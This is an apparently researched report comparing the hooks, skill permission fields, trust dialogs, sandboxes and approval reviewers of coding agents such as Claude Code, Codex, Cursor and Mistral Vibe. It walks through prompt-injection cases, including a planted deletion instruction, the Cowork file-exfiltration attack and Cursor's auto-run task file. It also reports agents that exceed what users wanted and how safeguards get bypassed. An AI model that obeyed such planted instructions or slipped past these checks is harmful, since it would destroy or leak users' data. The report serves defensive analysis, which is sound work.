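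*ADR 0005*, by the developer serpro69, describes porting to Codex a set of Claude Code hooks that kept the agent away from certain files. In Codex, a hook could block `cat .env` in the shell, but it could not stop the `read_file` tool from opening the same file. The developer considered building a replacement tool to enforce the list of forbidden files, but decided against the extra complexity. Instead, a hook at the start of each session gives the model the list and tells it to stay away from those files. For `read_file`, the rule thus became an instruction that a planted prompt might get the model to ignore. An update of 26 April narrowed the gap in hook coverage to file reading and web search.

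Claude Code's hooks also have gaps. If a user mentions a file with `@` in a prompt, Claude Code inserts its contents without a tool call, so by default no `PreToolUse` hook fires. On a Windows machine without Git Bash, Claude Code runs shell commands through PowerShell, so a hook that matches only `Bash` never runs. Anthropic advises people who need a firm prohibition to use permission rules instead of the filter that limits a hook to particular commands. Still, the ported policy covered more in Claude Code than in Codex.

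### Trusting somebody else's hook

If Maya downloads a project that contains hooks, the project's author may be able to run programs on her machine with her privileges. Codex copied Claude Code's hooks but was stricter about this risk.

Claude Code relies mainly on a dialog that asks the user to trust a whole folder. It normally picks up later edits to the hooks in settings files automatically. Its read-only `/hooks` menu shows what each hook runs and where it came from, but a user can't switch off a single hook without deleting its entry.

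Codex required the user to trust the project and then review each hook. It stored a hash of each hook's definition and skipped any hook whose definition had changed until the user reviewed it again. Installing a plugin did not count as trusting its hooks. Users could disable individual hooks, and a flag with "dangerously" in its name let automated runs bypass the review.

Datadog Security Labs observed that the review covered the hook's definition but not the contents of the script it pointed to. If Maya trusted `python3 check_delete.py`, someone who could rewrite that file could change what ran without changing the line she had approved.

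Hook trust can also temporarily reduce safety. Suppose Maya adds a stricter option to the command line of her own protective hook. Codex treats the hook as changed and skips it, leaving her database unprotected until she reviews the new definition. Codex prints a warning at startup, but she might not read it. Codex could avoid the gap by running the old definition until the review, but a user may have had good reason to replace it.

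Companies can avoid individual review by managing hooks centrally, and Codex and Claude Code offer nearly equal controls for this. In Codex, an administrator could mark hooks as managed, which made them trusted by policy and prevented staff from disabling them in the hook menu. The `allow_managed_hooks_only` setting blocked all other hooks. Claude Code's `allowManagedHooksOnly` setting does the same, except that it also allows hooks from plugins the administrator has forced on. Staff can't disable managed hooks through their own settings in Claude Code either.

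### When the script breaks

Codex's lenient treatment of failed hooks resembles Claude Code's. If a Claude Code hook crashes, times out or can't start, the action usually goes ahead. A mistyped path is enough to disable a guard, and Anthropic tells people to watch for an error notice the first time they use a policy hook. Exit code 1, the conventional sign of failure on Unix systems, doesn't block anything by itself, so a guard that relies on it alone never stops a command.

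Since version 2.1.295, Claude Code users can add `"onFailure": "block"` to a command or web hook to block the tool call if the hook crashes, times out or returns invalid output. The setting is optional, so older hooks generally behave as before. This prevents a broken script from halting all of a user's work, but only users who know about the setting can choose the safer behaviour.

Codex did fail closed in one place. A `PermissionRequest` hook can approve an action on the user's behalf, and in Claude Code it can also change the user's permissions at the same time. In Codex, the fields for changing permissions or inputs were reserved for future use, and OpenAI warned that returning them would "fail closed today". This strictness is sensible because if a script approves a command on condition that Codex rewrites it, and Codex can't, the approval doesn't apply to the command that would run.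 The same reasoning would have justified strictness about `ask`, since there too the script had not approved the command as it stood.

### OpenHands, Gemini CLI and Mistral Vibe

By July 2026, nine of the eleven agents that Barbaste and colleagues studied had some form of hook. OpenHands, an open-source agent, uses slightly altered versions of Claude Code's hook names, such as `pre_tool_use` and `post_tool_use`, and lets another agent handle them. It also looks for plugins in Claude Code's `.claude-plugin` folder. Google's Gemini CLI offers eleven hook events to its extensions. Barbaste and colleagues don't record which answers either product accepts from a hook, or what happens when a hook script fails, so similar names are weak evidence that a Claude Code safeguard would work in either product.

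Mistral Vibe, the coding agent from the French company Mistral, moved further from Claude Code's design. Between July and December, Mistral renamed its events from `before_tool` and `after_tool` to `pre_tool` and `post_tool`. Mistral's *Hooks* lists only two decisions, `allow` and `deny`. A failed hook produces a warning by default, but if the user sets `strict = true`, a hook that fails before a tool call denies the call. This setting is much like Claude Code's `onFailure`.

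Vibe uses a different file format for hooks, so pasting in Claude Code's settings won't work. A user could still write a new entry that points to an old Claude Code script, but that would be risky. Vibe expects a top-level field called `decision`, treats it as `allow` if it is missing, and accepts unrecognized fields, such as Claude Code's `hookSpecificOutput`, without an error. By Mistral's rules, then, an old script's `deny` has no effect in Vibe, and strict mode doesn't help because nothing has failed.

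| What a Claude Code script returns before a tool call | Claude Code, November 2026 | Codex, May 2026 | Mistral Vibe, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `permissionDecision: "deny"` | Blocks the call | Blocks the call | Ignores the field |
| `permissionDecision: "ask"` | Normally asks the user | Reports an error and continues | Ignores the field |
| `continue: false` | Stops the agent | Reports an error and continues | Ignores the field |
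| Exit code 2 | Blocks the call | Blocks the call | Warns, or blocks in strict mode |

The Vibe column is based on Mistral's written rules, not on a test. A call that passes the hook in Vibe still triggers the ordinary permission prompt if the user's settings require one.

Vibe has stricter rules for hooks that rewrite commands than its rivals describe in their documentation. It checks the rewritten command against the tool's input format, denies the call if the check fails, and shows it to the user in the permission prompt. If a user installs a plugin written for Claude Code, Vibe doesn't run the plugin's hooks and reports them as unsupported, so the user knows that any safety checks among them are missing.

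## Skill files: one permission field with different meanings

Mistral Vibe doesn't run Claude Code's hooks, but it can read Claude Code's skills. A skill is a folder containing a `SKILL.md` file with instructions for a task, such as checking a release or writing a changelog. Skills move between products more easily than hooks because they are mostly plain text for the model to follow. But the file starts with a short block of settings, called the frontmatter, which products treat differently. One optional setting, `allowed-tools`, skips permission prompts in Claude Code but removes tools in Docker's agent.

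### From Anthropic's product to an open standard

Anthropic launched skills on 16 October 2025 and published them as an open standard on 18 December, according to its *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025). Competitors adopted them quickly. OpenAI had added skills to Codex's documentation by 20 December, according to Willison's *Agent Skills* (2025). By July 2026, Barbaste and colleagues found support for `SKILL.md` in nine of their eleven harnesses, one more than supported MCP.

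The format is easy to copy because it is so small. Willison called it "deliciously tiny" but also "heavily under-specified". It has two required fields, a name and a description, and no rule about where to store skills. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, searches both Claude Code's own `.claude/skills` folder and the shared `.agents/skills` folder. Codex and Gemini CLI also read the shared folder. As of July 2026, Claude Code still did not read it, according to *Agent Skills Standardized the File Format* (2026), a comparison on a personal website.

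Some projects now write each skill once for several products. Chromium's *Agent Skills* describes a single collection for Gemini CLI, Claude and GitHub Copilot, among others, so authors often can't know which harness will interpret a skill's settings.

### One file in six products

Suppose Maya downloads a skill that lists recently changed recipes:

```markdown
---
name: recipe-history
description: Lists recipes that changed this week. Use when the user asks what is new.
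allowed-tools: Read Bash(git log *)
---

Run `git log --since="1 week ago" --name-only`.
Read the changed recipes and list their titles.
```

A harness normally shows the model only the name and description at first, and loads the instructions when a task needs them. The third setting could plausibly mean either that the skill may use the listed tools without asking, or that it may use only those tools.

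Agent Skills' *Specification* supports the first reading, since it describes the field as a list of "pre-approved tools the skill may use". It also marks the field as experimental and says support may vary. *Agent Skills Spec*, apparently an earlier version, noted that only Claude Code supported the field.

Suppose one of the changed recipes came from a website and contains a planted instruction to delete the whole recipe folder. The model reads it and tries to run `rm`, the command that deletes files.

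In Claude Code, the model can run `git log` without a prompt until Maya sends her next message. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* explains that every tool remains available and that the user's permission settings still govern tools not on the skill's list. Maya would normally get a prompt before `rm` runs, but if her settings already allowed it, the list would not prevent the deletion.

Four of the other products apparently do nothing with the list. Mistral's *Skills* is the clearest about this. Vibe reads the field but doesn't enforce it, and a skill can call any tool that the active agent allows. OpenCode's *Skills* describes other fields but not `allowed-tools`, and an older copy of OpenCode's manual states that the program ignores unknown fields. OpenCode also removes the frontmatter before giving the model the instructions, so the model never sees the list.

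The evidence for Codex and Gemini CLI is less direct. OpenAI's *Agent Skills* requires a name and description and doesn't mention `allowed-tools`. AgentOps' *Codex Skill API Contract*, a third-party guide to converting skills, says Codex ignores the field. Google's *Creating Agent Skills* describes only the name and description fields for Gemini CLI.

Docker's agent treats `allowed-tools` as a limit when it runs a skill in a sub-agent, a separate session with its own conversation. A skill can run this way if its file includes the line `context: fork`. According to Docker's *Skills*, the sub-agent normally inherits all the main agent's tools, but an `allowed-tools` list hides any whose name doesn't match an entry. Docker calls this the "Claude-Code-compatible" field, although Claude Code's version doesn't restrict anything.

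Maya's file would probably fail in Docker's agent even with the extra line. The standard separates the list's entries with spaces, but Docker describes the list as comma-separated or in YAML's list format. Docker also calls its file-reading tool `read_file`, not `Read`. By Docker's written rules, nothing would match and the sub-agent would lose all its inherited tools. Maya would soon notice because the skill wouldn't work. If she then added Docker's shell tool to the list, the sub-agent could run `git log` but also `rm`, because entries match whole tools, not individual commands. Docker's ordinary approval rules would still apply to the shell tool.

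| Product | What it does with `allowed-tools` | `git log` | `rm` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Pre-approves the listed tools for one turn | No prompt | Usual permission rules |
| Codex | Apparently ignores it | Usual permission rules | Usual permission rules |
| Gemini CLI | Apparently ignores it | Usual permission rules | Usual permission rules |
| OpenCode | Ignores it | Usual permission rules | Usual permission rules |
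| Mistral Vibe | Reads it without enforcing it | Usual permission rules | Usual permission rules |
| Docker's agent, in a sub-agent | Hides tools that don't match | Unavailable until Maya adapts the list | Unavailable unless she lists the shell tool |

The table reflects what the companies and AgentOps have written about these products, and a test might turn up differences.

### Protection that never existed

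A harness that ignores a pre-approval list may show more permission prompts, as Antigravity did when it ignored an `alwaysAllow` line. That can be safer, because the skill's author writes the list and may be a stranger to the user. Anthropic tells users to review a project's skills before trusting the project, "since a skill can grant itself broad tool access". So the products that ignore `allowed-tools` have not dropped a safeguard.

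The danger arises when skill authors believe that `allowed-tools` limits a skill to the listed tools. Correctless' *Disallowed-Tools Frontmatter*, the documentation of an add-on for Claude Code, states that tools missing from `allowed-tools` are unavailable. Its developer later added `disallowed-tools`, which does remove tools in Claude Code, to 12 skills that should never edit source files. The documentation presents this as a second layer of protection, but according to Anthropic, the first layer, `allowed-tools`, had never removed any tools.

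A tutorial from Claude Ninja could lead readers to make the same mistake. It describes a "read-only" skill that never modifies anything and gives it a list of tools for reading and searching, but that list would not stop the skill from calling an editing tool. The tutorial correctly warns against listing `Bash(*)`, which would let the skill run any shell command without a permission prompt.

The name `allowed-tools` makes this an easy mistake, and Anthropic contributed to it by discussing the field under the heading "Tool Restrictions" on an older page. At that time the field worked in Claude Code but had no effect in Anthropic's SDK for building agents. Anthropic now supports the field in the SDK too, and its SDK documentation explains that the list pre-approves tools without restricting the others.

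Ordinary use won't correct the misunderstanding. A skill that works as intended calls only the tools its author listed, so it does the same work whether the harness treats the list as a grant of permission or ignores it. The author would have to make the skill call an unlisted tool to learn that the harness doesn't forbid it.

Even if the permission field were a real limit, it would be coarse. grith's *An agent skill can hand a stranger your shell*, a software vendor's blog post, points out that `Read` doesn't specify which files and `Bash(git:*)` doesn't specify which repository or credentials. Claude Code's rules can be narrower than grith's examples, since a skill's author can pre-approve a single script in the skill's own folder. But the standard doesn't define tool names, so another harness may have no tool called `Bash` for the rule to match.

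### Restrictions that don't travel

Correctless needed Claude Code's `disallowed-tools` field, which isn't part of the open standard. A harness that ignores unfamiliar fields will silently remove the limit from any skill that relies on it. *Agent Skills Standardized the File Format* advises teams to recreate such restrictions in each product's own permission settings.

Claude.ai and Claude Code treat unfamiliar fields differently. Uploading a skill that contains `disallowed-tools` to claude.ai fails with an error that names the field. Claude Code, according to Anthropic, ignores any field it doesn't recognise and reports no error, so an author who mistypes the field as `disallowed_tools` loses the restriction. If a formatting error makes the whole settings block unreadable, Claude Code loads the skill with no settings. Losing a setting that grants permission only causes a few extra prompts,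 but losing a restriction leaves tools available that the author meant to block.

The guide for implementers of the Agent Skills standard is stricter on this point. It advises them to tolerate small faults, such as a name that is too long, but to skip a skill whose frontmatter they can't read.

The limit in Claude Code also lasts only until the user sends another message, while the skill's instructions stay in the conversation. For a lasting block, Anthropic directs users to the deny rules in their permission settings.

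Competitors have copied another restriction more faithfully. A skill's author can write `disable-model-invocation: true` to stop Claude from starting the skill on its own, which is useful for a skill that deploys a website. If Claude tries to start it anyway, Claude Code blocks the attempt and tells Claude not to carry out the steps another way. Vibe supports the field with the same meaning. OpenCode leaves the skill out of the list it shows the model, but the skill can still load if something requests its exact ID.

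Codex offers the same control through `allow_implicit_invocation: false` in a separate file, `agents/openai.yaml`. If AgentOps is right that Codex ignores Claude Code's field, a deployment skill imported from Claude Code loses this protection until someone writes that file. Codex's approval prompts and sandbox would still apply to any commands the skill runs.

This field may have spread further than `disallowed-tools` because it takes less work to implement. A harness can support it mostly by leaving one line out of a list, while `disallowed-tools` needs more code to remove tools mid-session and restore them later. The amount of work may also explain why Codex and Cursor kept `deny` and dropped `ask`.

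Skill authors have no dependable way to prevent a skill from running where its restrictions won't work. The standard's `compatibility` field can hold text such as "Designed for Claude Code", but Claude Code and OpenCode both accept it without acting on it.

### Trusting the folder and the skill

A newly downloaded project can include skills, so the standard's guide suggests that harnesses "consider" loading a project's skills only after the user marks its folder as trusted. Vibe does this. Anthropic describes a narrower rule for Claude Code, in which a project skill's `allowed-tools` grants take effect only after the user accepts the trust dialog.

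According to Google's *Managing Agent Skills*, Gemini CLI also prompts the user to confirm the source when installing a skill from a remote address, and to give permission each time the model activates a skill. The second prompt shows the skill's name, its purpose and the folder that the agent will be able to read, according to Google's *Agent Skills*. This is stricter than Claude Code, which normally lets Claude load a relevant skill by itself. But Maya would still be judging `recipe-history` largely by its author's description.

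According to OpenCode's *Agent Skills*, users can write rules that allow, refuse or require approval for skills by name. These rules control whether the model receives a skill's instructions, but not what it does afterwards, which depends on OpenCode's other permissions.

Docker added several protections for skills that come from the internet. In Claude Code, a skill can include a shell command that the harness runs while loading the skill, adding the output to the instructions. Docker copied the syntax but never runs such commands in remote skills. In local skills, it puts the commands through its normal approval policy, or skips them if the user started the skill directly. Similarly, when Claude Code downloads a skill from a user's claude.ai account, it leaves the skill's commands as text in ordinary sessions on the user's own machine.

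Docker users can also have a model screen a skill's text before the agent receives it. If the screening model fails, Docker refuses to load the skill, whereas most hooks in Claude Code and Codex let the action proceed when they fail. Docker notes that screening doesn't replace tool permissions or a sandbox.

### Registries and scanners

Barbaste and colleagues also report that skills now have registries and trust tiers. A registry is a public catalogue, somewhat like a browser's extension store, and some registries show security scan results beside each skill.

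On the registry skills.sh, Gen Agent Trust Hub's *skills-cli* (2026) gave one skill a pass and a risk level of "SAFE". The same page lists command execution, external downloads, remote code execution and prompt injection as risk categories. These labels may be consistent, because the skill is meant to install other skills, which requires downloading instructions from elsewhere. But the rating doesn't cover whatever the skill installs later.

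Another registry, Tessl, reports quality and security separately. Its *agent-tools* page shows a quality score of 95% for one skill, next to an advisory from the security company Snyk that suggests reviewing the skill before use. Each of these pages covers a single skill, so they show the kind of warning a user may get, but not how many malicious skills the scanners catch or miss.

Some agent software scans skills itself. ZeroClaw's *feat(skills): add trusted domain policy and transparent preloads* describes checks when a user installs a skill and again when the program loads it. ZeroClaw rejects skills that contain symbolic links, risky shell snippets or files that look like scripts, and it prompts the user before the first download from an unfamiliar domain. The ban on scripts is a strong precaution, but it excludes many legitimate skills, since the standard sets aside a folder for scripts.

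A skill can change after a user approves it. TanStack's Intent, a tool that finds skills inside software packages, lets developers list the packages they trust, and a future version will require this list. But developers approve the whole package rather than its particular instructions, and Intent doesn't alert them when an update changes a skill. Docker partly solves this by letting users pin a skill from GitHub to one exact version.

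Pinning doesn't cover software that the skill downloads when it runs. As grith notes, the standard's authoring guide has examples that use commands such as `npx` and `uvx`, which can download packages at run time. The Agent Skills specification has no equivalent of Manifest V3's ban on remotely hosted code.

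## Approval prompts and sandboxes in eleven coding agents

A skill that downloads new software when it runs can still do only what the harness lets it do. The harness sets those limits with approval prompts and, in some products, a sandbox. MCP requires neither, so a company that copies a competitor's agent can leave both out.

### The April and July snapshots

Barbaste and colleagues compared approval prompts and sandboxes in eleven agents whose code they read in July 2026. Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Mistral Vibe come from companies that train their own models. OpenHands, Aider, OpenCode, Pi, Hermes, OpenClaw and the tiny Mini-SWE-Agent are open-source projects. Only ten are coding agents, because OpenClaw is a personal assistant that people use through messaging apps and that hands coding work to other agents.

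The researchers had studied eight of these agents in April and kept their code, so they could see what each one had added in three months. Hermes, Pi and OpenCode joined the study in July. Source code is good evidence of copying because programmers sometimes credit each other in comments. For example, Hermes has an optional check in which a model approves or refuses a command, and its programmers credit Codex for the idea in a comment.

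The study's evidence on Claude Code is its weakest. Anthropic doesn't publish the source, so Barbaste and colleagues used a copy that had circulated publicly since March 2026. They had no newer copy in July, so they could look for code changes in only seven agents. They also read the agents' code without running it. They used Claude Code to help analyse the sources and draft the paper, and report that they checked its findings against the code.

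Some of Barbaste and colleagues' April conclusions did not last. The two largest agents at the time, Codex and Gemini CLI, were the only two with sandboxes for Linux, macOS and Windows, and the researchers suspected that size was the reason. In July they added Hermes and OpenCode, which are about as large as Gemini CLI was in April and have no sandbox of their own. The researchers now warn that lists of features go out of date within weeks, and Claude Code's default approval rule has since changed.

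### How a sandbox confines one command

Suppose Maya downloads a collection of recipes that comes with a script, `import.py`, and asks Codex to run it. The script imports the recipes, but it also tries to send her SSH keys to a stranger and add a line to her shell's startup file.

On Linux, Codex doesn't start the script directly. It starts Bubblewrap, a program that gives the script a restricted view of the computer. In simplified form, the command looks like this:

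```
bwrap --ro-bind / / \
      --bind /home/maya/recipes /home/maya/recipes \
      --ro-bind /home/maya/recipes/.git /home/maya/recipes/.git \
      --unshare-net --unshare-pid --unshare-user \
      python3 import.py
```

The first line lets the script read the whole disk but write to none of it. The second makes Maya's project folder writable, and the third makes its Git history read-only again. The `unshare` options cut the script off from the network and from the computer's other processes and user accounts. Codex also uses seccomp, a Linux feature that blocks chosen requests to the operating system.

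The script can still read Maya's keys, but it has no network connection to send them over, and its attempt to change the startup file fails. Linux applies the same limits to any program that the script starts. The limits hold even if the model missed the attempted theft and Maya agreed to run the script without looking at it.

The script can still delete the recipe database in the project folder. If Maya had saved the database in Git, she could recover it, because the script can't alter the Git history. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* also lists the project's `.codex` and `.agents` folders as read-only. This presumably prevents a command from changing Codex's settings or adding a skill for the next session.

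If a command needs the internet, Codex asks for approval to run it with fewer restrictions. The prompt therefore appears only when a command needs access outside the sandbox. On macOS, Codex enforces similar limits with Apple's `sandbox-exec` program, and on Windows it starts the command with reduced rights.

Data can also leave a sandbox through a connection that its designers deliberately allowed. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can contact only approved internet addresses, which have to include Anthropic's own service. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a reported attack in which a file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload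 because it went to an approved address. Anthropic has since added a check that rejects any key except the virtual machine's own.

### What each agent allows by default

The table uses newer manuals for Codex and Claude Code, and the source study for the other rows and Claude Code's sandbox entry. In September, according to OpenAI's *permission modes*, Codex still worked inside its sandbox and asked the user before doing anything outside it. Claude Code has changed more. New sessions in the terminal and in VS Code now start in auto mode, in which a model reviews risky actions instead of the user, according to Anthropic's *permission modes*. A dash means that Barbaste and colleagues describe no unattended mode in their account of the agent's safety features.

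| Agent | Sandbox | Default approval rule | Unattended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | On by default; Linux, macOS and Windows | Works freely in the project folder; asks before leaving it or using the internet | Can stop asking but keep the sandbox; another flag removes both |
| Gemini CLI | Available for Linux, macOS and Windows | Asks about each tool call | "YOLO" mode approves everything |
| Claude Code | Optional; Linux and macOS | Edits project files freely; a model reviews shell commands and other riskier actions | Ends the run after repeated refusals by the reviewer; another flag skips all prompts |
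| OpenHands | Containers or remote machines | Configurable: always ask, never ask, or ask about risky actions | "Never ask" setting |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | Optional containers or Bubblewrap | Doesn't ask, unless the user turns on confirmation | Stops at limits on steps, cost and time |
| Hermes | None on the user's own machine; can run in containers or remotely | Checks commands against 47 dangerous patterns | "YOLO" mode still blocks 12 patterns |
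| Mistral Vibe | None | Runs read-only commands; generally asks about others | A setting skips the prompts |
| OpenCode | None | Allows most actions in the project; asks about outside folders and `.env` files | Refuses anything that would need a prompt |
| Pi | None, but users can add one | Doesn't ask | Same as normal use |
| Aider | None | Offers a confirmation mode | – |
| OpenClaw | None | Requires approval for some browser and plugin actions | – |

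The agents differ most when nobody is there to answer a prompt. OpenCode rejects every action it would otherwise have asked about, while Gemini CLI's YOLO mode approves them all. Codex's `never` setting turns off the prompts but keeps the sandbox, so an overnight job can't use the internet unless its owner has allowed that in advance.

Hermes blocks a few actions even in YOLO mode, such as wiping the disk. It reads the YOLO setting only at startup, so a planted instruction can't switch the mode on partway through a session. A list of forbidden commands is a modest safeguard compared with a sandbox, because it covers only the dangers its author thought of.

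### What spread in three months

Two of the four model companies' agents had a read-only planning mode in April, and all four had one in July. In this mode, an agent can read and search the project but can't change anything until the user approves its plan. In Gemini CLI, for instance, the model is still given the full list of tools but can use only the read-only ones.

Two agents now have model-based approval reviewers. Claude Code already had one, and Codex added Guardian, which OpenAI's manual calls Auto-review. When a command would normally need the user's approval, Codex can send the planned action and a short version of the conversation to a separate model session, which assesses the risk against what the user has authorised. If the review fails or times out, the command doesn't run.

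Later changes add to the evidence of a trend, which would be thin with only one new adopter. Cursor's *Agent Security* lists a reviewing model that is also called Auto-review. It isn't clear whether it is on by default. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a log of changes to the manual, recorded it as the default in June, but Cursor's September page states that terminal commands need the user's approval by default.

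Anthropic moved fastest, releasing auto mode as a preview on 24 March and to all Claude Code users on 10 July, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). The mode became the default for individual and team subscribers from 14 August, according to Mboizi's *Anthropic Makes Claude Code Auto Mode the Default for Paid Users* (2026).

Part of the spread that Barbaste and colleagues report comes from their larger sample. In their count, file checkpoints, which let a user undo an agent's changes, went from one system to three. The two additions appear to be Hermes and OpenCode, which weren't in the April study. The larger sample doesn't affect the figures for planning modes, because all four agents were in both editions.

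The study reports no agent that gained an operating-system sandbox between April and July. Mistral Vibe added an option to work in a separate copy of the project, which protects the user's current files from unwanted edits but doesn't restrict what a command can do elsewhere on the computer.

### Why sandboxes did not spread

A planning mode is easy to build because the harness already distinguishes read-only tools from the others and can block the others. A reviewer is mostly a second request to a model, with a policy and a rule for handling unusable answers. A sandbox requires thousands of lines of code and different mechanisms for each operating system. Databricks had to build much the same mechanisms again for Omnigent, its program for running other companies' agents.

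OpenAI has invested more in sandboxing than the other companies studied, but it still had trouble making its sandbox work across different systems. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Sandboxing* still described native Windows support as experimental and recommended a Linux environment or a Docker container instead. Codex dropped support for the first version of Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL1) when its sandbox moved to Bubblewrap. The Linux sandbox can't start inside some containers, and OpenAI advises users in that situation to switch off Codex's own protection and rely on the container.

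The work of building a sandbox can't fully explain why some agents lack one. Anthropic has published its sandbox code for reuse, and Gemini CLI saved work by relying on programs that come with the operating system. OpenCode's developers had the resources to build an elaborate alternative that parses each shell command to work out which files it would touch.

Sandboxes also need continued work after release. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls them "high-maintenance" because users have to configure each new capability, and tasks that need the network or the rest of the computer don't work inside them. Unlike a planning mode, a sandbox can disrupt existing work from the first day, for example by making an ordinary installation command fail.

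The detectability hypothesis doesn't explain why only the sandbox failed to spread, since an MCP server can't detect any of these features. The amount of work each feature requires fits the results better, as it did with hooks. But three months is a short time to build a sandbox, so some companies may not have finished.

### Pi's case against a partial sandbox

Pi's developers deliberately left out a sandbox. They argue in their security documentation that a partial sandbox inside the program "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". Pi's tools run with all the user's permissions, and the developers accept that they can't protect against malicious instructions in a project's files. Users who want isolation can install an extension that adds Anthropic's sandbox or runs commands in a small virtual machine.

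People do misunderstand safety features, as skill authors did with `allowed-tools`. A user who trusts a leaky sandbox may approve commands she would otherwise have read first. Even the engineers who built Cowork's network filter misunderstood it. They thought of the approved addresses as safe destinations and overlooked what an attacker could do there.

Pi's objection is much weaker against a sandbox that the operating system enforces. It concerns limits inside the agent's own process, which a command may be able to get around. Bubblewrap's limits hold for the command whatever the agent does afterwards. They are partial because they leave the project folder exposed, but a manual can explain that in a sentence. OpenAI similarly warns that development containers provide substantial protection but don't prevent every attack.

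Pi's approach also protects only users who know they need protection and install an extension. Those who don't install one aren't given a false sense of security, but a malicious script can still read their keys and send them away. For most users, an incomplete sandbox seems better than none, provided its limits are described honestly.

### Cursor and workspace trust

Cursor is a code editor built on Microsoft's VS Code, so it inherited VS Code's safeguards, including Workspace Trust. When a user opens an unfamiliar project, VS Code prompts the user to decide whether to trust it, and the project can't run anything automatically until the user agrees. Cursor kept this feature but shipped with it turned off.

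Oasis Security's *Open Repo, Get Pwned (Cursor RCE)* (2025) demonstrated the consequence. A project can include a file like this one, at `.vscode/tasks.json`:

```json
{
  "version": "2.0.0",
  "tasks": [{
    "label": "setup",
    "type": "shell",
    "command": "./setup.sh",
    "runOptions": { "runOn": "folderOpen" }
  }]
}
```

In Cursor's default configuration, opening the folder runs `setup.sh` with the user's privileges. The user doesn't have to send the agent a message, and no prompt appears. With Workspace Trust on, VS Code blocks the task until the user trusts the folder.

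Imperva's *Cursor's Magic Comes with a Catch* reports that someone raised the problem on GitHub in November 2023, and the maintainer replied that Workspace Trust was off by default and that users could enable it. Cursor gave Oasis much the same answer in 2025 and promised new security guidance.

In October 2025, Cursor explained on its *agent security* page that it left Workspace Trust off by default because the restricted mode for untrusted projects "breaks AI and other features our users typically use Cursor for". It recommended opening untrusted projects in another program, such as a basic text editor. The default, the reason and the advice were the same in September 2026. Companies can turn Workspace Trust on for all their staff.

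This reason is not very convincing, because restricted mode applies only to projects that the user hasn't trusted, and clicking "trust" turns on every AI feature. In an untrusted project, the safeguard arguably should switch off an agent that reads files and runs commands. Snowflake's desktop agent, for example, stays disabled in a folder until the user trusts it. Zed, another code editor, added a trust feature in December 2025 (Swanson and Bulatov, 2025, *Zed Moves Toward Secure-by-Default*).

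A better defence of Cursor's default is that people would click "trust" without thinking if asked. Cursor's separate command-line agent does ask, and a user who works in many folders requested a way to skip the question (*--trust for interactive cursor-agent (or auto-trust new workspaces in CLI)*). But one question for each new project is a small burden compared with a prompt for each command.

A product can copy another's code and still weaken its safeguards. Cursor removed most of Workspace Trust's effect by changing one default, while Opera and Edge kept the extension permissions they inherited from Chromium.

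A trust prompt doesn't protect users if the program acts before they answer. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let a project's code run before Claude Code's trust dialog appeared. In one, Claude Code read the project's settings at startup and ran a hook defined there. Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before processing the project's configuration.

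Accepting the dialog can also let code from the project run before the user types anything, as Datadog Security Labs found when it tested Codex and Claude Code on a Mac. Codex started an MCP server listed in the project's settings. In Claude Code, the project's settings changed where the computer looks for programs, so when Claude Code called Git, it ran a fake `git` from the project. In both cases, the user had chosen to trust the folder, but a user who only wanted to read the code might not realise that she was agreeing to run it.

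### Whether a lost prompt is lost safety

Claude Code originally asked users for approval before every change and most commands. Anthropic found in its usage data that people approved about 93% of these prompts, and concluded that they paid less attention as they saw more of them, an effect called approval fatigue.

The 93% approval rate doesn't prove fatigue by itself, because most actions a coding agent proposes are harmless and a careful user would approve them too. Users also refused about 7% of prompts. Judging how useful the prompts were would require knowing how many dangerous actions users refused and how many they approved.

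*From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 developers by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), gives better evidence of inattention. Developers reported how often they approved each of seven types of action, such as running destructive commands, without close review. For at least one type, 64% said they often did so. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, not significantly lower than the 67% among everyone else. Developers who read code carefully therefore don't necessarily read the prompts carefully, and a command that copies a password may leave no trace in the code.

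Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also approved more actions unread and were no more likely to use other safeguards.

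The survey has clear limits. Wu and colleagues recruited volunteers through social media and a paid research platform, and they discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people had answered too quickly. The developers reported their own habits, and nobody checked whether the actions they approved were harmful. Some prompts still seem to work, since only 21% of developers often approved requests to read passwords and other sensitive files without looking closely, compared with 36% for internet access and outside tools. This is a reason to keep prompts for the most sensitive actions and ask less often about the rest.

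When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, the number of prompts fell by 84% because commands inside the sandbox could run without approval. That figure measures interruptions, not prevented harm. Still, the sandbox replaced prompts that many users weren't reading with a firm limit, so removing them probably did little or nothing to weaken protection against theft over the network or damage outside the project.

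Auto mode is riskier because it replaces the user's judgement with a model's. The agent can read files and edit the project without review. A reviewing model checks everything else, including shell commands. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't use them to get an action approved. A quick first check flags anything suspicious, and a slower second check decides whether to block it.

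Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The first check alone would have blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones. Anthropic accepted a higher miss rate to reduce interruptions: with the second check added, the reviewer blocked only 0.4% of the ordinary actions but missed 17% of the dangerous ones. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for both checks together could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

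The test can't show whether people would have done better, because Anthropic collected some of the 52 cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for somebody who carefully checks every prompt. It was more confident in August, when *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that auto mode caught more dangerous commands than manual review in the company's tests. That is plausible given how people treat prompts, but Anthropic was testing its own product.

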